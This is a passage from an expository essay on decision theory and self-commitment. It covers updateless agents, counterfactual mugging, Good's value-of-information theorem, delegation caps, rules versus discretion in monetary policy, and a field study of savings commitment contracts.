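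Soto calls a decision theory stable if it always acts as its own resolute version would. Kollin thought this begged the question because it makes resoluteness the standard, and he asked whether instability is a fault.

Part of the disagreement is about what "inconsistent" means. The sophisticated planner never breaks a plan, but it is inconsistent in a broader sense: before the toss it thinks paying on heads would be best, and after the coin lands heads it doesn't want to pay. But Kollin's question about whether this inconsistency is a fault remains, and the case for updatelessness largely depends on the answer.

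An updateless agent also differs somewhat from a resolute planner. McClennen's resolute planner carries out a plan it adopted, while an updateless agent follows the policy it *would* have adopted, even for a problem it had never thought about. Christopher Meacham describes a similar rule, cohesive decision theory, in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010). Under this rule, the agent should follow the strategy with the highest expected utility according to its initial probabilities and utilities. Meacham stresses that the agent doesn't need to have made a plan, or to have willpower or foresight.

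### Committing now and committing in retrospect

An ordinary updating agent can reason its way to something close to updatelessness. It knows it will meet problems it can't list in advance, so it resolves now to treat each one as it would have wanted to if it had known about it today. In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (updateless decision theory), Julian Stastny (2023) calls the result "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent started with.

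The scope of this commitment depends on X, the agent's original decision theory, and on when the agent commits. Causal decision theory values an act by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory values it by what the agent should expect on learning that it performs the act. Suppose the agent commits after the stranger has made his forecast but before it learns how the coin landed. An agent following son of causal decision theory won't pay on heads, because its commitment came too late to affect the forecast. An agent following son of evidential decision theory may pay, because committing is evidence about what the stranger forecast. If the agent committed after learning that the coin had landed heads, it has no reason to pay under either theory.

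| What had happened when the agent committed | Son of causal decision theory | Son of evidential decision theory | Fully updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither forecast nor toss | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Forecast made, coin unknown | Refuses | May pay | Pays |
| Coin known to be heads | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The fully updateless agent pays in every row because it acts on a prior from before any of these events. It honours a commitment that nobody made, possibly one dating from before the agent existed. In *Against dynamic consistency*, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that there was no earlier self "who floated around in a void" and could have bound the later one.

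Anyone who accepts such commitments must still decide which beliefs they rest on. Meacham considers the agent's first actual probabilities but finds that choice arbitrary. He prefers the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence, and mentions a third option, the initial probabilities of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

Stastny considers other reasons why an agent might pay in the bottom row. It might care about what happens in the world where the coin landed tails, perhaps because it thinks that world exists too. Or it might suspect that it is a simulation the stranger is running to make his forecast. Suppose the stranger runs one such simulation whenever the coin lands tails, and an agent that sees heads thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the simulated one. Paying then costs $100 with probability one half and earns its real counterpart $1,000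 with probability one half. The expected gain is again $450, even though the agent updates on everything it sees.

The simulation argument is fragile, though. It conflicts with the assumption that the stranger is honest about the coin. And, as Stastny notes, the stranger could simulate an agent that reasons the same way but has different goals. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing by paying to benefit one that wants staplers.

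### Degrees of updatelessness

An agent can be updateless about some kinds of information and update on others. At one extreme, it chooses its whole policy using its first prior, and at the other, it updates on everything. Soto notes that the theories in between don't form a single scale, because two theories may each ignore something the other takes into account.

Mathematical facts are a disputed case. Suppose the stranger replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, and an even digit counts as heads. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks even and odd are equally likely, so paying again has an expected value of $450. Once it calculates that the digit is even, it knows that an odd digit was never possible. Stastny sees no good reason to care what would happen in an impossible world, though he acknowledges that a stranger somewhere might have bet on the opposite parity.

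One commenter on Soto's post proposed that the agent update on its own calculations but stay updateless about what it observes. It would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still do well in problems like Newcomb's. It would lose out in mathematical muggings, but the commenter expected these to be rare. Soto replied that, as the philosopher W. V. Quine argued, there is no sharp boundary between truths of logic and truths of experience. He also worried, more practically, that other agents might not respect this distinction and could exploit those that did.

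No agent can be updateless about all of mathematics, because choosing a policy takes calculation. At most, an early version of the agent with little computing power can decide how a later version should respond to results that the early version can't yet obtain. The early version will choose a crude policy if it calculates very little first, but if it calculates a lot, it will already have taken many of those results into account.

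### The case for building it in

The usual argument for making an AI updateless has three steps:

1. An agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior.
2. An agent that does this has no incentive to rewrite its decision rule, while an updating agent sometimes does.
3. Designers should therefore make an agent updateless from the start.

DiGiovanni denies that the agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior. The argument rests on *time-slice rationality*, the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea that a person's earlier and later selves are different decision makers. They may share values, but they have different evidence, and each should do what is best given its own. DiGiovanni applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The agent can see $1,000,000 in the large box and $1,000 in the small one, and the predictor filled the large box only if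 it expected the agent to leave the small one. The later self can't make it any more likely that the large box is full, so it should take both. The policy of taking only the large box is best only from a standpoint that is still uncertain about the contents. The later self isn't uncertain, so it should still take both, even though a defender might describe its decision as a choice of policy.

DiGiovanni also answers an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about a traveller stranded in a desert. A driver will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him once they arrive. In the desert she would gladly strap on a bomb that goes off if she doesn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why she shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni compares this to asking the traveller's mother to burn $5 because the driver demands it. The mother wants her daughter to live just as much as the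 daughter does, but when the demand comes, the daughter is already safe in the city and the driver is harmless. Unless the traveller's earlier self bound her to pay, she has no more reason to do so than her mother has to burn the money.

Meacham anticipates the complaint that a reasonable agent should act on its current probabilities instead of its initial ones. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" already means maximising expected utility by current beliefs. DiGiovanni accuses the defenders of updatelessness of begging the question too, and both charges seem to be right. Bermúdez (2010) suggests that resolute choice divides people because it seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which an agent has to act.

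Acting on the prior is harder to defend in extreme cases. In a variant of a problem by the philosopher Will MacAskill, the last person alive must take one of two boxes. Taking the right box will cover his home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. A long-dead predictor, which was wrong once in a trillion trillion cases, put a live bomb in the left box if it expected him to take the right one, and otherwise left it empty. The man can see a bomb in the left box. According to his prior, a policy of taking the left box almost certainly saves him the cleaning, at a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death. If he would have accepted that risk beforehand, he should take the left box under the updateless rule, even though he can see that he will burn to death.

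Some sympathisers would therefore read updateless theories as theories of commitment. On this reading, decision theory still determines which act is rational when the agent chooses, and the updateless rule describes what the agent should bind itself to beforehand. A person could make one general commitment today, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The man facing the bomb would then be keeping an earlier commitment, and his act would not have to count as rational.

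This reading resolves much of the dispute, since DiGiovanni agrees that it can be reasonable for an earlier self to turn itself into an updateless agent. But the reading supports only commitments that the agent actually makes early enough, and it leaves open whether merely resolving to do something is enough to commit the agent. DiGiovanni can see how resolving to go to the gym makes it easier to go later, but he struggles to imagine talking himself into feeling worse about taking both boxes when he can see that both are full.

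Demski and colleagues prove a version of the claim that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, there is another under which it leaves its code alone and does everything the rewritten agent would have done. They assume that outcomes depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, so a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron gets the same result as one that convincingly pretends to. The two policies therefore have the same expected utility, and no policy that includes rewriting can beat the best policy without it.

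That assumption could fail for an AI whose code others can read, because they might reward the edit itself. Demski and colleagues also find the result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, so there is no later self that makes its own decisions and that the earlier self would have to trust. A realistic agent has to work out much of what to do as it goes along. They prove a similar result for Dai's original rule, which considers one act at a time, but only by assuming there are no traps like the red button.

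However, an updating agent's wish to rewrite itself may not count against its decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that agents do badly in some situations only because they can't bind themselves. For example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Taking each piece is a gain whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the loss. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not her decision theory.

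Meacham disagrees, arguing that giving Eve a way to bind herself changes the problem, and that doing well in a different problem doesn't excuse bad advice in this one. Omniscience would also help her, but a decision theory has to advise agents who aren't omniscient. He grants that Eve's inability to bind herself would excuse the advice if every rule did as badly without binding. But cohesive decision theory can do better, since it permits her to stop after finitely many pieces without binding herself.

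Meacham doesn't expect a good theory to recommend itself to every agent. He describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes she will drink if she goes. Her best strategy, if she could follow it, is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink once she is there. A sophisticated planner would stay at home. An updateless agent can thus repeat the naive planner's mistake when it can't rely on itself to carry out the policy it selects.

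Instead of building in the commitment from the start, designers could build an updating agent and let it decide when to bind itself. If they trust its other decisions, they have some reason to trust this one. The main drawback is the timing problem from the table above. Someone may have forecast the agent's behaviour from its design before it first ran, and an agent that follows causal decision theory would not make a commitment that covers that forecast.

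Its designers may still be able to influence such a forecast. In a comment on his original post, Dai suggested the rule "do what my creator would want me to do". The agent would imagine that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input, and then look up the response to the input it has received. On this account, the earlier standpoint is that of real people who could make the commitment before they knew how the agent's coins would land. This is a more ordinary reason for the agent to stick to its prior than a bargain struck before it existed. But it gives the agent no reason to disregard facts that the designers already knew, and it also commits the agent to any mistakes in the beliefs they build in.

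## When is binding worth the loss of flexibility?

An agent that binds itself gives up the chance to act on what it learns later, and often gains nothing in return. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free information before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of this theorem in the 1920s.

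Suppose the commuter from the earlier example, who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of snow, values driving at 10 on a dry day and 0 in snow, and the train at 6 in any weather. If she has to choose on Sunday, she will drive, which is worth 7 on average. If she can wait until Monday to see the weather, she will drive when it is dry and take the train when it snows, which is worth 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 6 = 8.8 on average.

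### Good's theorem and its limits

The general proof is almost as short. Let P(o) be the prior probability of observation *o*, and V(a, o) the expected utility of act *a* given *o*. Choosing now is worth

max_a Σ_o P(o) · V(a, o),

and looking first is worth

Σ_o P(o) · max_a V(a, o).

Let a* be the best act for an agent that doesn't look. After each observation, the agent can still choose a*, so the best act available is at least as good as a*. Each term of the second sum is therefore at least as large as the corresponding term for a* in the first. Looking is strictly better if some observation with positive probability would make another act better than a*.

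For the same reason, no policy fixed in advance can beat a free agent that looks and then chooses. But the proof relies on four assumptions:

1. Looking costs nothing and doesn't change what the acts lead to.
2. The later self replaces its prior with the probabilities conditional on what it observed.
3. The later self has the same utilities as the earlier self and maximises them.
4. The outcomes don't depend on anyone's forecast of whether the agent will look or how it would respond to what it sees.

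Binding can pay only where at least one of these fails.

Gathering information can itself do damage. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a reader who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, unless she first found out who the villain was.

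The later self may also fail to learn properly. Strotz used Ulysses as an example of changing preferences, but Skyrms treats him as someone who distrusts a coming change in his beliefs. Ulysses expects the Sirens to convince him, wrongly, that the rocks are safe. Someone who expects to learn trusts her future beliefs. She puts the chance of rain at 80 per cent today on the supposition that she will put it at 80 per cent tomorrow. Skyrms shows that this trust is enough for Good's theorem even when the agent can't say what it might observe, or expects only to think harder. An agent therefore has reason to bind itself against influences it distrusts, but not against surprises in general.

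When preferences shift, a person's earlier and later selves no longer have the same utilities. Someone who booked the longer massage and now wants the shorter one still maximises utility, but according to her new preferences. Her earlier self may therefore get more of what she wanted by removing the choice in advance.

When a predictor responds to the agent's policy, as in counterfactual mugging, the assumption about forecasts fails, and the agent can't find the best policy by maximising each term separately.

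Skyrms gives another example in which an agent would refuse free information. Someone facing Newcomb's problem may peek into the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who get this offer. An agent that follows evidential decision theory knows that if it peeked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and it regards this as evidence that the closed box would be empty. Without peeking, it would take only the closed box and probably find the million, so it refuses to look.

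An agent that follows causal decision theory loses nothing by peeking, since it would take both boxes anyway. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for causal decision theory in general, but Schwarz disagrees. In one of his counterexamples, a predictor has put $1 into a black box if she expected the agent to look out of the window, and otherwise $2 into a white box. The agent initially thinks the two cases are equally likely. The weather doesn't matter, but if the agent looks, it will conclude that she expected it to look, and take the black box. If it doesn't look, it will take the white one. A causal agent believes that looking can't change what is in the boxes, so beforehand it values the black box at 50 cents and the white one at $1, and therefore prefers not to look.

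### Narrow and broad commitments

Even when a predictor is involved, the agent can still use what it learns in other decisions. Suppose an agent expects a counterfactual mugging, and a friend will also give it $20 if it can tell him how the coin landed. It can commit to paying if mugged and use the coin's result everywhere else. This narrow commitment is worth $450 from the mugging and $20 from the friend. If the agent instead committed to ignoring the coin altogether, it would have to guess when the friend asked, and would expect only $10 from him.

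The narrow commitment works because the agent can foresee both situations and tell them apart. An ideal updateless agent would work out all such exceptions in advance, because its policy covers every possible observation. A real agent can't list every game that others might base on a fact like the trillionth digit of π, or every use it might find for that fact.

An agent could commit to doing whatever its prior recommends in every situation. This would cover muggings it hasn't thought of, but it would also tie the agent to crude early guesses about everything else. Alternatively, the agent could learn all the facts first and then decide which ones to act on, but that decision would depend on the facts. An agent that already knows the coin landed heads would rather treat this mugging as an exception and keep its $100.

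The trade-off also returns when the agent can foresee a situation but can't recognise it. Suppose only some of the strangers who offer the mugging are honest, and the rest always claim the coin landed heads and never pay. If half are honest and the agent can tell which, a commitment to pay only the honest ones is worth $225 per encounter. If it can't tell, it has to pay everyone or no one, and paying everyone is worth 0.5 · 450 − 0.5 · 100 = $175. If only one in ten is honest, paying everyone loses $45 on average. The agent should then pay no one, and it forgoes the $45 per encounter it would gain on average if it could pay only the honest ones.

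Governments face similar limits when they write rules. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, note that policy rules leave out contingencies for the same reasons that private contracts do. Halac and Yared likewise note that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every shock, so some discretion may be optimal.

Foreseeing a contingency also helps little if only the later self can observe it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, consider a person who is tempted to overspend but may also have a genuine need for money. If an outsider could verify her need, she could sign a contract that let her spend more only when the need was genuine. Otherwise, her tempted self can always claim to need the money.

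### How tightly to bind

A small model can illustrate how an earlier self should restrict a later self that is better informed but biased. The state is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the right act is the number equal to the state. The later self sees the state but wants an act that is higher than the state by *b*. The earlier self doesn't see the state, and its loss is the squared distance between the act and the state. Economists call this a delegation problem. Bengt Holmström began studying such problems in 1977, with managers in place of later selves.

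Let *b* be 0.4. A later self that is free to choose always picks an act 0.4 too high, for a loss of 0.16. If the earlier self fixes the act at 0.5, the average loss is the variance of the state, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The earlier self can also set a cap and let the later self choose any act up to that level.

The best cap is 1 − *b*, or 0.6. A cap of *c* changes the act only in states above *c* − *b*, where the later self would like to exceed it, and the act in all these states is *c*. A single act has the smallest squared error when it equals the average of the states in which it is taken, which here is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting *c* equal to this average gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

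A cap of 0.6 restricts the later self in states above 0.2. In states below 0.2, the act is still 0.4 too high, which adds 0.2 · 0.16 = 0.032 to the average loss. States above 0.2 add another 0.043, for a total of 0.075. The cap therefore does slightly better than the fixed act and much better than leaving the later self free.

| Bias *b* | Best cap | Loss with freedom | Loss with the act fixed at 0.5 | Loss with the best cap |
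|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.1, the loss from fixing the act would be about eight times the loss from leaving the later self free, and even the best cap hardly helps. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the best cap restricts the later self in every state and leaves it no discretion.

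These losses are calculated on the assumption that the prior is right. Suppose that *b* is 0.4 and the earlier self chooses its rule as before, but the state actually lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The loss is now 0.333 under the fixed act and 0.243 under the cap. Under freedom it is still 0.16, because the later self sees the actual state and its only error is its bias. The next table adds the case where the states are lower than expected.

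| Rule | Prior right: state between 0 and 1 | State really between 0.5 and 1.5 | State really between −0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Act fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Cap at 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.243 | 0.133 |

The fixed act does equally badly whichever way the prior is wrong. The cap blocks only high acts, so it does much less harm if the states turn out lower than expected. In that case, it still does better than leaving the agent free to choose.

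An agent that doubts its prior can work out how much doubt would make each rule worse than freedom. If it thinks the states might all be 0.5 higher than its prior implies, freedom is better than the fixed act once the probability of this shift exceeds about 31 per cent, and better than the cap once it exceeds about 51 per cent. A doubtful agent could also raise the cap. The figures depend on the squared losses and the even spread of states, so they illustrate the trade-off and don't estimate it for any real agent.

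### Why a minimum-savings rule can be optimal

The small model compared only three rules. Amador and colleagues asked what the best restriction would be if the earlier self could choose any restriction at all. In their model, a person divides her money between spending *c* now and savings *k* for later. Before she chooses, she learns how urgent her present need is, which they represent by a number θ. Her earlier self wants to maximise the expected value of

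θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W are the utilities of spending now and later. Her later self maximises

θU(c) + βW(k),

where β measures her present bias, as before. The earlier self knows β and how likely each level of need is, but only the later self learns the actual need.

If β is 1, there is no temptation, and the earlier self should leave every option open. If the need is certain, it should leave only one option. When there is both temptation and uncertainty, it could set a minimum for savings, forbid some amounts in the middle of the range, or require the later self to waste money whenever she spends a lot, which economists call "money burning".

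A later self with need θ wants to spend what the earlier self would spend with a need of θ/β. Suppose that needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and that β is 0.8. A later self with a need of 1 wants to spend what the earlier self would spend with a need of 1.25, which is within the range. But a later self with a need above 1.2 wants to spend more than the earlier self would approve of at any possible need. Letting such selves choose different amounts would only let them overspend by more, so the earlier self should hold them all to the same limit.

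The limit should also apply to some smaller needs. Amador and colleagues show that it should begin at the need θ_p for which θ_p/β equals the average of all needs at or above θ_p. Here θ_p is 1, so the limit applies half the time. The cap in the small model likewise equalled the average of the states in which it applied.

If the person has $100 and both utilities are logarithmic, the rule requires her to save at least $44.44. When her need is most urgent, at 1.5, she would save only $34.78 without the rule, while her earlier self would want her to save $40. The rule therefore makes her save slightly too much in an emergency, but exactly the right amount when her need is 1.25.

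The best minimum rises as the temptation grows. In this example it is about $48 when β is 0.6, and at 0.5 it reaches $50 and applies at every level of need. A person who misjudges her own bias will set the wrong minimum. If her β is 0.6 but she believes it is 0.8, she will choose $44.44 instead of about $48. A fully naive planner will see no reason for a minimum.

Whether a minimum is enough on its own depends on how likely the different needs are. Suppose the earlier self also forbids a narrow band of spending levels. Some later selves who would have chosen an amount in the band now spend less, which the earlier self welcomes, and others spend more. If the density of needs drops steeply across the band, most of them will spend less, so the ban is worthwhile. Amador and colleagues prove that a minimum-savings rule is optimal if and only if

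(1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

never decreases as θ rises to θ_p. Here *f* is the density of needs and *F* is the probability of a need no greater than θ. The condition always holds when the density never falls, and for almost any distribution when β is close to 1. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two other results in the paper. They showed that money burning can be part of the best arrangement when there are only two levels of need, and that with a continuum of needs it can apply to the most urgent one.

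Where the condition holds, the person needs only an account that pays the same interest as her other savings but doesn't allow withdrawals until later. She would put the minimum into it and keep the rest available. The result extends to any finite number of periods if her needs in different periods are independent. Halac and Yared study governments whose shocks persist, so that a bad year makes another one more likely.

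### Rules and discretion in monetary policy

Economists have long debated how far to restrict a central bank. Milton Friedman argued for rules in 1948 because he thought policymakers know too little about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott assume policymakers know both, but still favour rules because the public anticipates policy. In their inflation example, the public understands the economy as well as the government does and can at least partly predict its decisions. Since the government has no private information, it loses nothing useful by following a rule that depends on public data.

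The choice is harder when the central bank can respond to a shock that the public hasn't seen. In Haubrich and Ritter's model, society's loss is

(π − π^e − K + u)² + aπ².

Here π is inflation and π^e is the inflation the public expects. K is how far output normally falls short of the ideal, *u* is a random shock, and *a* is the weight society puts on inflation. Suppose K is 1, *a* is 2, and the shock has mean 0 and variance 1. A central bank with full discretion offsets part of each shock, but it also faces the temptation Kydland and Prescott described, which leads to average inflation of 0.5 and no extra output. A rule of zero inflation removes the average inflation but prevents the bank from offsetting any of the shocks.

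Kenneth Rogoff proposed a solution between these two. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), he showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. The extra weight she puts on inflation should be large but finite, because such a banker lets employment vary too much when supply shocks are large. The public must know her priorities when it forms expectations, and she must be able to respond to shocks afterwards. The table applies this idea to Haubrich and Ritter's loss function.

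| Policy | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full discretion | 0.5 | 2.17 |
| Zero inflation always | 0 | 2.00 |
| Banker who puts a weight of 5 on inflation | 0.2 | 1.83 |
| Ideal rule that responds to each shock | 0 | 1.67 |

A weight of 5 is close to the best in this example and closes about two thirds of the gap between full discretion and the ideal rule. Under the ideal rule, the central bank would offset a third of each shock without adding to average inflation. Nobody could enforce that rule if only the bank could observe the shock.

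*The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2005) studies a setting where everyone agrees on what is good for society, but only the central bank knows how much inflation the current state of the economy justifies. The bank is therefore tempted to claim every period that the economy needs a stimulus. In the paper's main example, the ideal inflation rate is θ/2, where θ is the bank's private information and averages zero. A bank with full discretion chooses θ/2 + U, where U is the natural rate of unemployment. It responds correctly to its information, but inflation is always too high by U. Full discretion is then better than a fixed rate of zero only if U² is less than half the variance of θ.

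Athey and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of economies, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank chooses freely. In these economies, society gains nothing from a more elaborate arrangement in which the bank reports its information and loses some of its later freedom if it asks for high inflation too often. The economist Matthew Canzoneri had conjectured in 1985 that the best arrangement would be complex. As the temptation to inflate grows, the best cap falls, until it applies in all circumstances and leaves the bank no discretion. The proof requires a condition on the distribution of the bank's private information, and they give examples where the condition fails and the best rule depends on the bank's past reports.

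Like the minimum-savings rule, the inflation cap restricts the later decision-maker only in the direction it is tempted to move. The earlier party must therefore know that direction, but it doesn't need to know the state.

### Escape clauses and the option to wait

A rule that suits ordinary shocks can do badly in an emergency. Rogoff (2021) criticised central banks for being so dogmatic about inflation targets that they left too little flexibility for "outside-the-box events". Susanne Lohmann (1992) proposed a way to combine commitment with such flexibility. In her model, a government appoints a banker who is strict about inflation, but can still overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. Both the government and the banker must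 be able to see the shock, and the public must understand the arrangement when it forms its expectations.

In the small model, letting the later self overrule a commitment at a penalty helps when the prior is wrong. Suppose a strict guardian enforces the cap of 0.6 and also sees the state. The later self can overrule the guardian for a penalty of 0.64, in the same units as its own squared error. With a bias of 0.4, it would do so only in states above 1. If the prior is right, such states never occur, and the average loss is still 0.075. If the state instead lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the guardian has to allow higher acts in states above 1 to avoid being overruled. The average loss is then 0.102, compared with 0.243 under the rigid cap and 0.16 under freedom.

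This depends on the guardian adjusting the cap in time. If no one can adjust it, the later self overrules it in half of the states and incurs the 0.64 penalty each time. If that penalty benefits no one, the average loss rises to 0.42, worse than under the rigid cap. A smaller penalty would waste less each time, but the later self would overrule the cap more often, including when it wanted to only because of its bias.

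Expectations can also undermine an escape clause. Suppose a government has fixed its exchange rate but may devalue in an emergency. If workers expect a devaluation, they will demand higher wages to compensate for it. The country's exports then become more expensive, which may cause the emergency.

A government can also keep its flexibility by waiting to commit. Haubrich and Ritter criticise earlier work for treating the choice between rules and discretion as a one-time decision. In their model, the government sees each year's shock before deciding whether to adopt a rule of zero inflation. It must keep the rule forever once adopted, but if it waits, it can still adopt the rule the next year.

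With the values used in the table above and a discount factor of 0.95 per year, adopting the rule is better than keeping discretion forever, whatever the current shock. But the government should wait whenever the shock is larger than 1.02 in either direction, which happens about 30 per cent of the time. The rule would do better in the current year for shocks of up to 1.22, so between 1.02 and 1.22 the government accepts a slightly larger loss now to be able to respond if next year's shock is extreme.

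Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. When Haubrich and Ritter raise the variance of the shocks by 10 per cent, the government commits only if the shock is smaller than 0.957, and the probability that it commits in a given year falls from about 70 to 65 per cent. They also consider governments that can abandon a rule at a cost. Such a government is slow to drop a rule for the same reason, so whether it follows one at a given time depends partly on its history.

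In this model, the government loses little by waiting to commit, because the public forms new expectations each year after seeing whether it has committed. But an agent may wait too long if someone forecasts its behaviour from its design before it commits.

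## What happens when people commit themselves in advance?

A minimum-savings rule works well if the person who sets it knows how strong her temptation will be. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) tested how people fare when they design such a rule for themselves. She worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and surveyed 913 people, most of them women, who managed their household budgets and expected a large expense such as school fees or house repairs.

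The bank's marketers helped them draw up savings plans with a goal, a date three to six months away and regular instalments. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household earned in a week. The bank also offered everyone an ordinary savings account with 100 pesos already in it. John then divided the sample at random:

- Half could turn the plan into a binding contract. A client who signed it chose a penalty, which would go to charity if she fell three instalments behind. She could set it as high as she liked, but no lower than 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals.
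- A quarter could open an account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached either her goal amount or her goal date. It didn't oblige her to deposit anything more.
- The last quarter, the control group, had only the plan and the ordinary account.

When the marketers offered the accounts, 27 per cent of people accepted the instalment contract and 42 per cent accepted the withdrawal restriction. By the goal date, the control group had saved an average of 27 pesos. The instalment offer raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, and the withdrawal offer raised them by 148 pesos. These averages include the people who turned the offers down, so the effect on those who accepted was larger.

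Yet of the 114 clients who signed the instalment contract, 63, or 55 per cent, defaulted, and the other 51 completed their plan. Those who defaulted typically paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and for 31 of them the penalty took everything in the account. Of the clients with the withdrawal restriction, 79 per cent made no deposit after the first. Only 2 of the 39 who had locked their money away until they reached a goal amount reached it.

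The offer may still have done more good than harm overall. John calculates that the 51 successful clients could have reimbursed all the penalties by paying 223 pesos each, about 8 per cent of their average savings goal. If reaching the goal was worth more to them than that, their gains exceeded the defaulters' losses.

### Why people choose penalties that are too weak

Four out of five instalment clients chose the lowest penalty the bank allowed. John explains this with a model of partially naive planners, who foresee that they will change their minds but underestimate how much.

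Suppose a client must pay an instalment of 150 pesos one week to get something worth 200 pesos to her the next, and her β is 0.5. When the instalment is due, the 200 pesos feel like 100, so she will pay only if the penalty for missing it is at least 50. A sophisticated planner sets the penalty at 50, pays the instalment and gains 50 pesos. A partially naive planner sets a penalty that she thinks will be just enough but is always too small.

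| β she believes she has | Penalty she sets | Does she save? | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully naive) | 0 | No | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | No | −10 |
| 0.6 | 30 | No | −30 |
| 0.51 | 48 | No | −48 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 50 | Yes | +50 |

Planners who slightly underestimate their own weakness lose the most. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009) derived this pattern in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*. In their example, a gambler can put herself on the exclusion lists of all casinos within a certain distance of her home. If she chooses too short a distance, she goes to the trouble of excluding herself, then drives to a casino further away and gambles anyway. Teaching her a little more about her weakness may only lead her to choose a longer distance that is still too short.

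Heidhues and Kőszegi point out limits to this result. It requires a penalty that people can adjust finely and a temptation that they either resist or give in to completely. If the only penalties available are, say, 20 and 100 pesos, the planner who believes her β is 0.6 will choose 100, which works. If people can give in by degrees, a weak penalty may at least reduce how much they give in. The result also requires the planner to be certain of her mistaken belief. If she thinks it likely enough that her bias is as bad as it really is, she will choose a penalty that works.

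A sophisticated planner may decide not to commit at all. Suppose a client has a one in three chance of an emergency that would make it impossible to save, and she would still have to pay the penalty. If her β is 0.2, she needs a penalty of 110 pesos to make herself save. She would expect to lose about 37 pesos through emergencies and gain about 33 from saving, so she declines. A client with the same β who believes it is 0.7 thinks a penalty of 10 pesos is enough. She expects to lose only about 3 pesos through emergencies, so she signs up and then defaults.

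The model therefore predicts that, among people with the same bias, those who are more aware of it will sign less often, choose higher penalties when they do, and default less. To test this, John classed people as present-biased if they demanded more to wait a month starting today than to wait a month starting later. To measure awareness, she asked everyone to imagine winning ten restaurant meals to use over two years, and took the gap between how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. The results for present-biased people fitted all three predictions.

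This evidence is suggestive at best. The measure combines choices about money with imagined choices about food, and John classified only 17 per cent of the sample as present-biased. The result on penalties comes from only 109 clients.

### Bad luck or bad forecasts?

John's main evidence that the defaults weren't simply due to bad luck, such as a client losing her job or falling ill after signing a sensible contract, is their timing. Of the 63 defaulters, 35 stopped right after the opening deposit. If emergencies were equally likely in every week, about the same share of the remaining clients should have dropped out each week.

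Those 35 were 31 per cent of all instalment clients. John estimated from a later survey that a person had a 2.8 per cent chance of an emergency in a given week. Even the person who reported the most emergencies averaged only 0.19 per week. A tropical storm struck the region in early December, but 41 accounts were already in default by then. People who knew they were prone to emergencies should also have avoided the contract, but John found no sign that they did.

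Bad luck played some part, since clients who reported more emergencies during the savings period were somewhat more likely to default. Clients with less say over household decisions were also somewhat more likely to default. They may have discovered that saving every week caused arguments at home, so some defaulters may have misjudged their families more than themselves. Overoptimism about income is a less likely explanation, because defaulters had not overestimated their future income significantly more than successful clients had.

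After the goal dates passed, the bank let clients apply for the instalment account again. About two thirds of the successful clients did, compared with only 29 per cent of the defaulters. Some may have had nothing left to save for, but the difference suggests that many defaulters came to see the contract as a mistake.

### How often people follow through

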